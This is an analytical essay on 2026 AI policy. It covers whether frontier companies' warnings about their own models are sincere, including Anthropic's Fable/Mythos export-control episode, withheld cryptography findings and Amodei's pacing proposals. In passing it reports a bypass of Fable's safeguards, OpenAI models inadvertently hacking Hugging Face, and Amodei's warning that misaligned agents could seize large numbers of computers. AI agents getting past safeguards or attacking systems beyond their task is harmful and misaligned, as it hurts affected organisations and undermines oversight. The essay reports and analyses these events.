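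In late November the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the campaign. The report had prompted this request within two weeks, before anyone outside the company had been able to confirm its figures.

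## Companies' warnings that their own models are dangerous

Anthropic's account of the 2025 hacking campaign described harm that had already happened. Frontier companies also warn that their models are dangerous before anyone has misused them. Such a warning is a company's voluntary statement that its product could seriously harm people.

A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous because it is very good at a job that customers pay for, so a company's warning about the danger also advertises the model. A bank that learns it could be a target has a reason to buy the model to check its own systems. In most industries, such a warning would be a claim against interest, meaning a claim that harms the speaker if people believe it. For example, a carmaker who said that the brakes might fail would sell fewer cars.

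### Alarm, advertisement or a case for rules

A company may warn that its own model is dangerous because it is sincerely alarmed, because it wants to advertise what the model can do, or because it wants rules that would burden rivals. It can easily have all three motives. An executive may be frightened of a model, know that the fear attracts customers, and want a rule that smaller companies can't afford to follow. Each motive still predicts some behaviour that the others don't.

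If the alarm is sincere, the company should give up things it could have kept, including when nobody would notice. It should report its worst findings to officials in private, and disclose failures that make it look careless as well as results that make its model look powerful.

If a company's warning about its own model is an advertisement, we should expect the warning to be public, to emphasize the model's abilities, and to come close to launches and share sales. We should also expect the company to sell the model more widely fairly soon afterward.

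A company that warns about its own models in order to burden rivals can be expected to propose a rule that burdens them more than itself, and to become less enthusiastic if the rule turns out to bind mainly itself.

Many facts fit more than one of these readings. A company that releases a model only to selected customers may be protecting the public, trying to make the model look exclusive, or dealing with a shortage of chips.

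### From Mythos Preview to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for public release. The company let a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test the model under a programme called Glasswing. According to HSF Kramer, Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

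Anthropic gave up public sales of its best model, which is some evidence that its warnings were sincere. How much it gave up is unclear. It had said that chips were scarce, so it might not have been able to serve everyone anyway, and the testers were among the most likely future buyers.

President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary government review on 2 June. Anthropic then released two versions of a newer model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards removed. It had shown the model to the government beforehand and said that American officials, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests frontier models) and others had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

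Anthropic received a letter from the government at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, days after Fable's release. The letter ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

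The letter gave no details of the danger. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and resells its models, but it also develops competing ones, so its interest in the matter is unclear.

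In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the researchers had found only a few minor, publicly known flaws that other available models could also find. It had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. Her view calls for a little caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she was giving her own professional judgment on the record.

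According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic fixed the problem. David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix it and that Fable would then return to general release.

Anthropic had warned for two months that models of this kind were exceptionally dangerous. In June, it defended itself by saying that what the researchers had got out of Fable was ordinary. Both statements can be true, since a partial failure of the safeguards need not expose the model's strongest abilities. But officials who had believed the warning had reason to worry about what a more determined attacker might get.

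### Whether the warnings caused the order

The immediate trigger was Amazon's report. Anthropic's warnings may have made the report look more serious, because the whole case for selling Fable to the public was that its safeguards kept people from using abilities the company considered too dangerous to release freely.

But officials had other reasons to worry, including their own tests of Fable. On 24 June the AP news agency reported that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American government systems, according to HSF Kramer. The same month a joint body of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered cyberattacks and said "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The joint body's statement named no company.

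The government's treatment of OpenAI also suggests that officials were reacting to what the models could do. On 26 June OpenAI said it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would limit the model to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, possibly because Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, or because Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

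Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings about its own models led to the controls. Commerce Department records might settle the question, and a lawsuit against the government by Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, could conceivably make some of them public.

### The terms of the release, and the cost

The government also let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations on 26 June. Critics called the administration's choice of organisations unfair and opaque, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls altogether.

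In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, according to Fortune (2026).

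Four weeks earlier, the executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing and made this kind of review voluntary. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick nevertheless wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. By imposing a control and then withdrawing it, Commerce had obtained from one company much of what the order left optional.

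Anthropic lost sales of its two newest models for 19 days. To resume sales, it added a safeguard against the technique in the Amazon report, and it says the safeguard works 99.9% of the time. CyberScoop reported that the company expected the safeguard to also block more harmless requests for coding help. Foreign customers had learned that they could lose access to an American model in an evening, and HSF Kramer advised businesses to plan for that. The damage to Anthropic's finances can't have been severe, since investors valued it at roughly $1 trillion when the controls ended. It listed its shares on 19 November.

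This loss is large for an advertisement, but Anthropic did not choose it, so it is weak evidence of why the company issued the warnings. Decisions that Anthropic made voluntarily and that hurt its business are better evidence. Before the order, for example, it had decided to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, and said that this hurt it with customers.

The episode also provided evidence about whether Anthropic wanted rules only for other companies. On the day the order shut down its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company that only wanted to burden its rivals might have dropped the subject. But Congress had not passed such a statute, so supporting one had no immediate consequences for the company, and the wording allowed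 Anthropic to support the power while objecting to its use. After the controls ended, Anthropic said it would develop a common scale for rating safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If officials adopt that scale, smaller developers will have to meet a standard written by some of the largest companies in the industry.

### Checking the warnings against outside evidence

*Security expert* (Crilly, 2026), a Washington Examiner column published the day after the controls ended, reports one security expert's view that Anthropic's dire warnings were "pure hype". Crilly adds that Anthropic was presenting itself as the one responsible company, in contrast to OpenAI and xAI. The column is probably right about the marketing, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the models can do what Anthropic says, which an outsider with access can test.

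The UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers tested Fable's safeguards before its release. Anthropic said none of them had found a way to defeat the safeguards across the board, though it expected someone eventually would. This is the company's own summary of the testers' work, and it doesn't show how dangerous the model would be without the safeguards. The AP's report that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified government systems is more direct evidence of that danger and supports Anthropic's warning, although finding a vulnerability is only the first step of an attack.

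OpenAI gave a similar warning on 1 September, when it announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly. It said Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI rated its own model, so the rating can't establish whether the warning was accurate.

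OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time, as Axios noted, so they had to persuade investors that their models were valuable and governments that the models were safe. Rating a model "critical" and restricting its release helped a little with both. The timing fits the view that the warnings were advertising, but almost any date in 2026 would have been close to a launch or a share sale.

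A few days before the Astra announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell the defences that hospitals or water companies would buy if the warning alarmed them. But the letter followed real incidents. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The day before the letter, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This admission is better evidence of candour than the letter, because it made OpenAI look careless and gave customers no reason to buy defences.

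### The cryptography findings

Anthropic first announced publicly that its models could find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two results obtained with Mythos Preview. The first is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. The second is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. Outsiders could easily check the HAWK result, because an attack on a weakened version of the scheme takes a few hours to run and either works or fails.

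The companies kept their more serious findings private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

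Rumours spread that AI companies were withholding encryption breakthroughs. On 28 November, in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026), a consultant in applied mathematics, used public evidence to offer a reason to doubt them. A week later, two of the companies announced that they had been holding back findings.

On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several codes designed to resist quantum computers. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. Two days later the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

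The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), its guidance told them to remove several common encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken them. Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) made that claim in its headline. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Investors knew there was a problem with a method but could not tell which one.

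The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Anonymous sources told Reuters that both companies and Google had agreed. Anthropic had been holding off since October and Google since November, according to the Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*.

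On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings. They also said they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

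The statement does not mention a pause. In it, the companies defend the research, saying that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Reuters' sources are right, a reader could accept every sentence and still misunderstand what the companies were doing. The companies also say that they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but decline to publish exactly when they found them, so only the government can check whether the reports were prompt. They may have had a good reason to withhold the dates, which could help a rival estimate how hard the discoveries were.

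The months of secrecy are still the best evidence in 2026 that some of the alarm is sincere. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November without announcing a discovery that would have brought it great publicity. But the companies were consulting the government on what to disclose and when, which weakens this evidence because their silence may partly reflect the NSA's wishes.

Officials were also in an unusually good position to judge the claim. The NSA employs people who can check the mathematics behind a weakness in an encryption method, whereas a company's account of what Chinese laboratories do with its models' answers depends on evidence in China. The disclosures made an existing plan more urgent. The agencies said they were responding partly to them, but Trump had already signed an order in June that gave agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until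 2035 to finish.

Companies' warnings may also lead to new restrictions. Reuters' sources said that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, early access for the agency to significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide such matters. Those rules would bind OpenAI, but a company that already briefs the NSA could meet them far more easily than a start-up or a university department with foreign students.

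The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award in 2012, argued against slowing the research, and the companies cited her in the statement. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), supports careful disclosure, including giving defenders time to repair systems before anyone publishes an attack. But she objects to slowing discovery itself, because cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it and nobody can assume that only a few American laboratories will make a discovery. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The company could gain from more interest in cryptography, but readers can judge her argument without taking her word for it.

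A rough calculation supports her. If Chinese laboratories are about seven months behind in cryptography, as they have been on average in AI, they could repeat a discovery from the summer of 2026 early in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems by mid-2027, and the government's first deadline for its most important systems is 2030. A pause by three American companies would therefore stop protecting these systems before the moves were finished.

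The pause is easier to justify as a defence against theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work. A company that stops looking for new attacks has fewer for China to steal, but it also learns less about which other methods are weak, which the engineers replacing those methods need to know.

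## Calls for regulation and the charge of regulatory capture

Companies that warn about their own models usually then ask for rules, and their opponents usually reply that the rules would protect the companies. David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic several times in 2026. According to Axios, he applied the term "regulatory capture" to the legislation that Dario Amodei outlined at the end of November. The term has a fairly exact meaning in political science, and people who apply it to AI tend to leave out the elements that are hardest to prove.

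### What would count as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) applies this to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. A few large companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while everyone else loses too little to organise against it, so laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies already selling it. Dickinson would rather leave AI to courts and general laws, such as those on negligence and fraud.

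If all regulation serves the industry, calling a particular rule captured adds nothing. In their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define a captured rule more narrowly, as one that repeatedly serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's own intent and actions. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to say what the public interest required, and show that the rule departs from it in the industry's favour and that the industry caused the departure. A company's support for a rule does not establish capture, because the rule may also serve the public. Carpenter also counts cases in which an industry weakens or blocks rules the public needs, which he calls corrosive capture.

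The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why moral and self-interested motives for regulation are hard to separate. When a town bans Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists support the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it closes the legal shops for a day. Politicians can accept help from both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. Anthropic's critics say it acts as both Baptist and bootlegger on AI regulation. Yandle's example also suggests a test of sincerity, because a sincere Baptist would want the ban to cover bootleggers too.

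The law professor Wendy Wagner described a less visible form of regulatory capture, information capture, in which companies send a regulator so much technical material that only the companies can follow the argument. This can happen without bribes or friendships, even if every document is accurate.

No federal law yet sets safety rules for frontier models, so strictly speaking there is no such law to capture. Critics are predicting what a proposed rule would do, and readers can check that prediction by working out whom the rule would burden.

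### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

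The claim about speed has some outside support. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, got access to internal Anthropic data. In November it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate in detail. The forecast about the internet is only Amodei's opinion. His main example was a rival's accident, which suited Anthropic, although he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

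Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators such as METR roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

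On 30 November he turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

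Sam Altman had agreed with the September essay within hours, and Elon Musk responded favourably. Axios lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as another supporter. Their agreement would be good evidence if they stood to lose from a slowdown, but Anthropic was ahead by then, and companies that are behind gain when everyone slows down. Expressing support also required no sacrifice until a company changed what it did.

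By its own account, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a model that advances the frontier to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

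The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimated the effect of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout, and a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These figures are very uncertain because they come from a model of events that haven't happened.

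Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can be expensive for the company and do little for safety. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is sincere than that its plan would work. The timing weakens even the evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic revealed the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it no longer had to persuade people to buy them in the offering.

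### Whom the rules would burden

Amodei's proposals would affect a closed developer, a start-up and an open-weight publisher very differently. The entries below are inferences from the proposals, since nobody has published cost estimates.

| Proposal | Leading closed developers | Smaller developers | Open-weight publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and incident reports | Moderate: they train and use the most new models | Small if the law exempts them | The same as for closed models of equal ability |
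| Mandatory testing, with power to block | Delay, and some lost sales | Severe for a company with only one product | Severe near the frontier, because nobody can recall a published model |
| Evaluators inside the company | Loss of secrecy, little money | Heavy without an exemption | Loss of secrecy about training, less about the finished model |
| Wait of 60–90 days before using a model for AI research | Slower research, but sales could continue | None until they reach the frontier | None while they trail; at the frontier they might have to delay publication |
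| Agreed limits on pace | Lower spending, but a shrinking lead | Time to catch up, if the limits leave them out | Time to catch up, if the limits leave them out |

The cost of compliance is probably a minor part of the burden. If a team of evaluators costs $3 million a year, the expense would be negligible for Anthropic, which was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August. A company with revenue of $100 million would spend 3% of it on the team, which is why exemptions matter. But frontier models are expensive to train, and for a company that spends $1 billion on development, the team would add only 0.3%.

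Delay hurts small companies more than large ones. When the government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models in June, the company could still sell its older ones, whereas a start-up with one model would have had nothing to sell. A mandatory test with no deadline could therefore protect large companies even if the test were free. A rule that a model passes automatically unless the tester objects by a deadline would remove most of that advantage.

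A power to block model releases would affect open-weight publishers most. They can't withdraw a model after release, so a careful regulator would demand more evidence from them beforehand. There would be a good reason for the stricter rule, but it would still remove cheap competitors to Anthropic.

Amodei has tried to answer the charge of regulatory capture. In July he said that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, but he also wanted tighter chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight models* (2026). In August he supported giving open-weight models near the frontier the same tests as closed ones, as 第一财经's *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑* (2026) reported. This is fair in principle, though the same test would still cost an open-weight publisher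 more.

The waiting period looks the least like capture, because a company that only wanted to keep its lead wouldn't ask for it. The wait would bind only companies with a much stronger model than before, so at the moment it would slow Anthropic, OpenAI and Google while everyone else caught up. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If Lifland's estimate is right and the followers didn't slow down, the wait would cut that lead by about half.

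A slowdown would make more commercial sense if combined with chip controls and action against distillation. Amodei also supports three export control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Chip controls and action against distillation hold back Chinese followers, many of whom publish open weights. With those rules in place, a leader could slow down without losing much of its lead, and American developers further back would also gain some time. The package has a respectable public justification too, since a slowdown that hands the lead to China would not make anyone safer. The public and private reasons support the same policy, so this is another example of Yandle's difficulty.

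Amodei's position on state law goes more clearly against his company's interest. Closed developers gain when federal law preempts state law, but Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

Anthropic had been less clear before that. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "surgical" preemption, which would have left the states free to act on matters outside the federal law, such as child safety. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, would have preempted so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure it was better than passing nothing. The November essay may show that the company listened to its critics, or that it takes positions in public that it does not insist on when drafting legislation. The text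 of the next bill it supports will be better evidence of its position than either essay.

### An agreement among rivals

Antitrust critics object mainly to companies agreeing on a pace. Competitors who agree to release products more slowly risk breaking the law, because such agreements usually make customers pay more and wait longer. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

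The history of the chip industry lends some support to their suspicion. The 1986 semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan also restrained competition, and it probably cost American buyers far more than American chipmakers gained. If the leading AI companies agreed to train fewer large models, each would save a great deal of money without fearing that the others would get ahead, so they would have a reason to favor the agreement even if the models were safe.

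But the critics need to deal with the problem that the exemption is supposed to solve. If each company believes that slowing down alone would only help its rivals, none will do it, however worried they all are. Sacks's answer to Amodei in September was "go ahead, you guys are the frontier", along with advice to stop pretending to need permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). This is a good answer to a company that asks for permission to slow itself down, but it doesn't address a request to make rivals slow down at the same time. It also can't show whether Anthropic is sincere or cynical, because either kind of company would want the rule to cover competitors.

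The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law can already distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel. Companies could more easily defend sharing a test for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to each other, because neither requires an agreement on output. An agreement on when to release models is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, and an outsider would need to set the limits and end them. Congress had already written an antitrust bill of the kind the companies wanted, according to Saunders, but House leaders were focused that week on bills about who pays for the power that data centres use.

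### The arguments about motive

Sacks has argued that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only it can easily follow. He dismissed the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He said that waiting for approval would handicap the United States against China. A Fortune newsletter, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), describes the exchange, which began with a podcast in August.

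On the podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard from several people he trusted that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it. An anonymous second-hand account is also easy to give and hard to check, so a regulator should give it no more weight than an unsupported warning from the other side.

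Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. His best example was California's SB 53, which he said exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The law's heaviest duties do start at $500 million, but a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a report when it releases the model. Amodei also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing is expensive.

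Sacks has a better argument about where the threshold should fall. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill set it at 10²⁵ computing operations and would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher. But American laboratories have been increasing the computing power used for training about fivefold a year, and at that rate it grows tenfold in less than a year and a half. A fixed threshold can cover only the leading companies when Congress writes it and ordinary start-ups a few years later. Congress could avoid this by requiring regular updates or by adding revenue thresholds that smaller companies wouldn't meet.

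Sacks also has a stake, since he invests in technology companies that stricter rules could burden. Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology at George Washington University, has no obvious stake and reaches the opposite conclusion about regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

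That remark is less persuasive than it sounds, because postponing the sale would not have made any model safer. Karpf makes a stronger point about evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can report what it sees at Anthropic, but it can't fine the company or stop a training run, and Anthropic decides what METR may publish. The power to block models in Amodei's November outline would largely meet this objection if Congress passed it. Until then, Anthropic can end its voluntary arrangement.

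Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, makes the commercial case against Amodei, arguing that Anthropic "cannot afford for AI to lose its effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. She may be right about what Anthropic needs, but this is evidence only of a motive, and Carpenter and Moss require more than that to establish regulatory capture.

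Some critics want AI companies to prove their sincerity by making a bigger sacrifice. In *An open letter to Dario*, the programmer Jake Gold (2026) asks Amodei to support a law that would make companies publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold says he believes Amodei is sincere and that such a law would slow things down. It probably would, since investors would pay much less for a model that anyone could copy. But it would also give every attacker a version whose safeguards are easy to remove. Amodei could refuse for the reasons he has always given, so his refusal wouldn't reveal much about his sincerity.

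### The employees' letter

Two months before Amodei's first essay, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement on the same subject, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatories. The signatories warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace that work deliberately.

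This request is much harder to interpret as regulatory capture than Amodei's. It contains no threshold, licence or test that could burden a smaller company, and calls only for governments to develop the means to slow down if they later decide to. But its modesty also made it easy to sign, since an employee who thinks progress should stop immediately and one who thinks it should probably never stop could both agree to it.

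The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and many of the others presumably own shares in their employers. Their wealth depends on AI doing well, so in that respect the warning runs against their interests, although a reputation for responsibility may help their companies. The thousand signatures are not fully independent evidence, because people in the same few laboratories see the same results and talk to one another.

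Employees of competing companies had signed the call for pacing by July, which makes it harder to argue that it was invented for Anthropic's share sale. People outside the industry wanted something similar. A letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, eight days before Amodei's essay, called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

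### What researchers have measured

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 experts on AI policy what regulatory capture would look like in the United States and how companies might achieve it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the funding and shaping of academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts worried mostly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

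That is nearly the opposite of Sacks's charge, and closer to corrosive capture. The interviews can't settle which account is right, because they record what 17 people believed in 2024, and experts who study industry influence may be quicker than others to see it. They also couldn't show that a company had changed a particular rule.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) study the evidence that companies and others give to officials. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies, and kept 2,664, mainly by dropping those without an attachment of at least two pages. They then used AI models to find every source the comments cited, sorted the sources by type, and compared businesses with universities, governments, civil society groups and others.

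Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence for a given length than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. They concluded that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. They also found that a small group of organisations accounted for over half of all self-citations.

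The result is reassuring about public filings but less so about other channels, because a company that can brief officials in private has little reason to put its best evidence in a public file. Counting citations also misses companies' internal test results, which an official might find more persuasive than academic papers. The extraction was imperfect, though good enough to compare groups. The model found about 90% of the sentences that human readers had marked as containing a citation, and about 18% of the sentences it reported were wrong.

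An agency can also cite a comment without following it. According to Tran and colleagues, Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited and then rejected comments from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that officials want a record that will stand up in court. Companies and critics who judge a company's influence by how often agencies mention it will therefore overestimate that influence.

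Other research summarised in the same paper found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, though computer analyses of large numbers of comments find at best a weak link between what commenters ask for and what they get. These studies cover federal agencies in general, so they provide little evidence about a law on frontier models, which Congress would write without a comparable public record of comments.

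AI companies' efforts to influence Congress are most visible in their spending. Lobbying disclosures show how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. The campaign funding that followed was much larger. The political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million, and Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

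So the side that wanted lighter rules had at least five times as much money in these two funds. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and his fund opposed the sort of law that Altman later endorsed. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but a senator trying to work out what OpenAI wants could reasonably give the donation more weight than the endorsement. These figures don't show that any vote changed, since donors usually support candidates who already agree with them.

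### Washington's answer

By early December 2026, the calls for binding federal rules had not produced a statute. Three days after the September essay, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". House Speaker Mike Johnson had gone on two television programmes that weekend to oppose a moratorium, warn about China and say that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", which is true of Congress and the White House but ignores the other chief executives.

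This outcome is evidence against the theory that Anthropic has captured its regulators, since a company that had done so would presumably have got its bill. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic was trying, and it fits the opposite charge rather well, because the companies and investors who opposed binding rules got what they wanted. But that charge also requires proof that they caused the outcome, and President Trump, who has long disliked regulation, may have needed no persuading.

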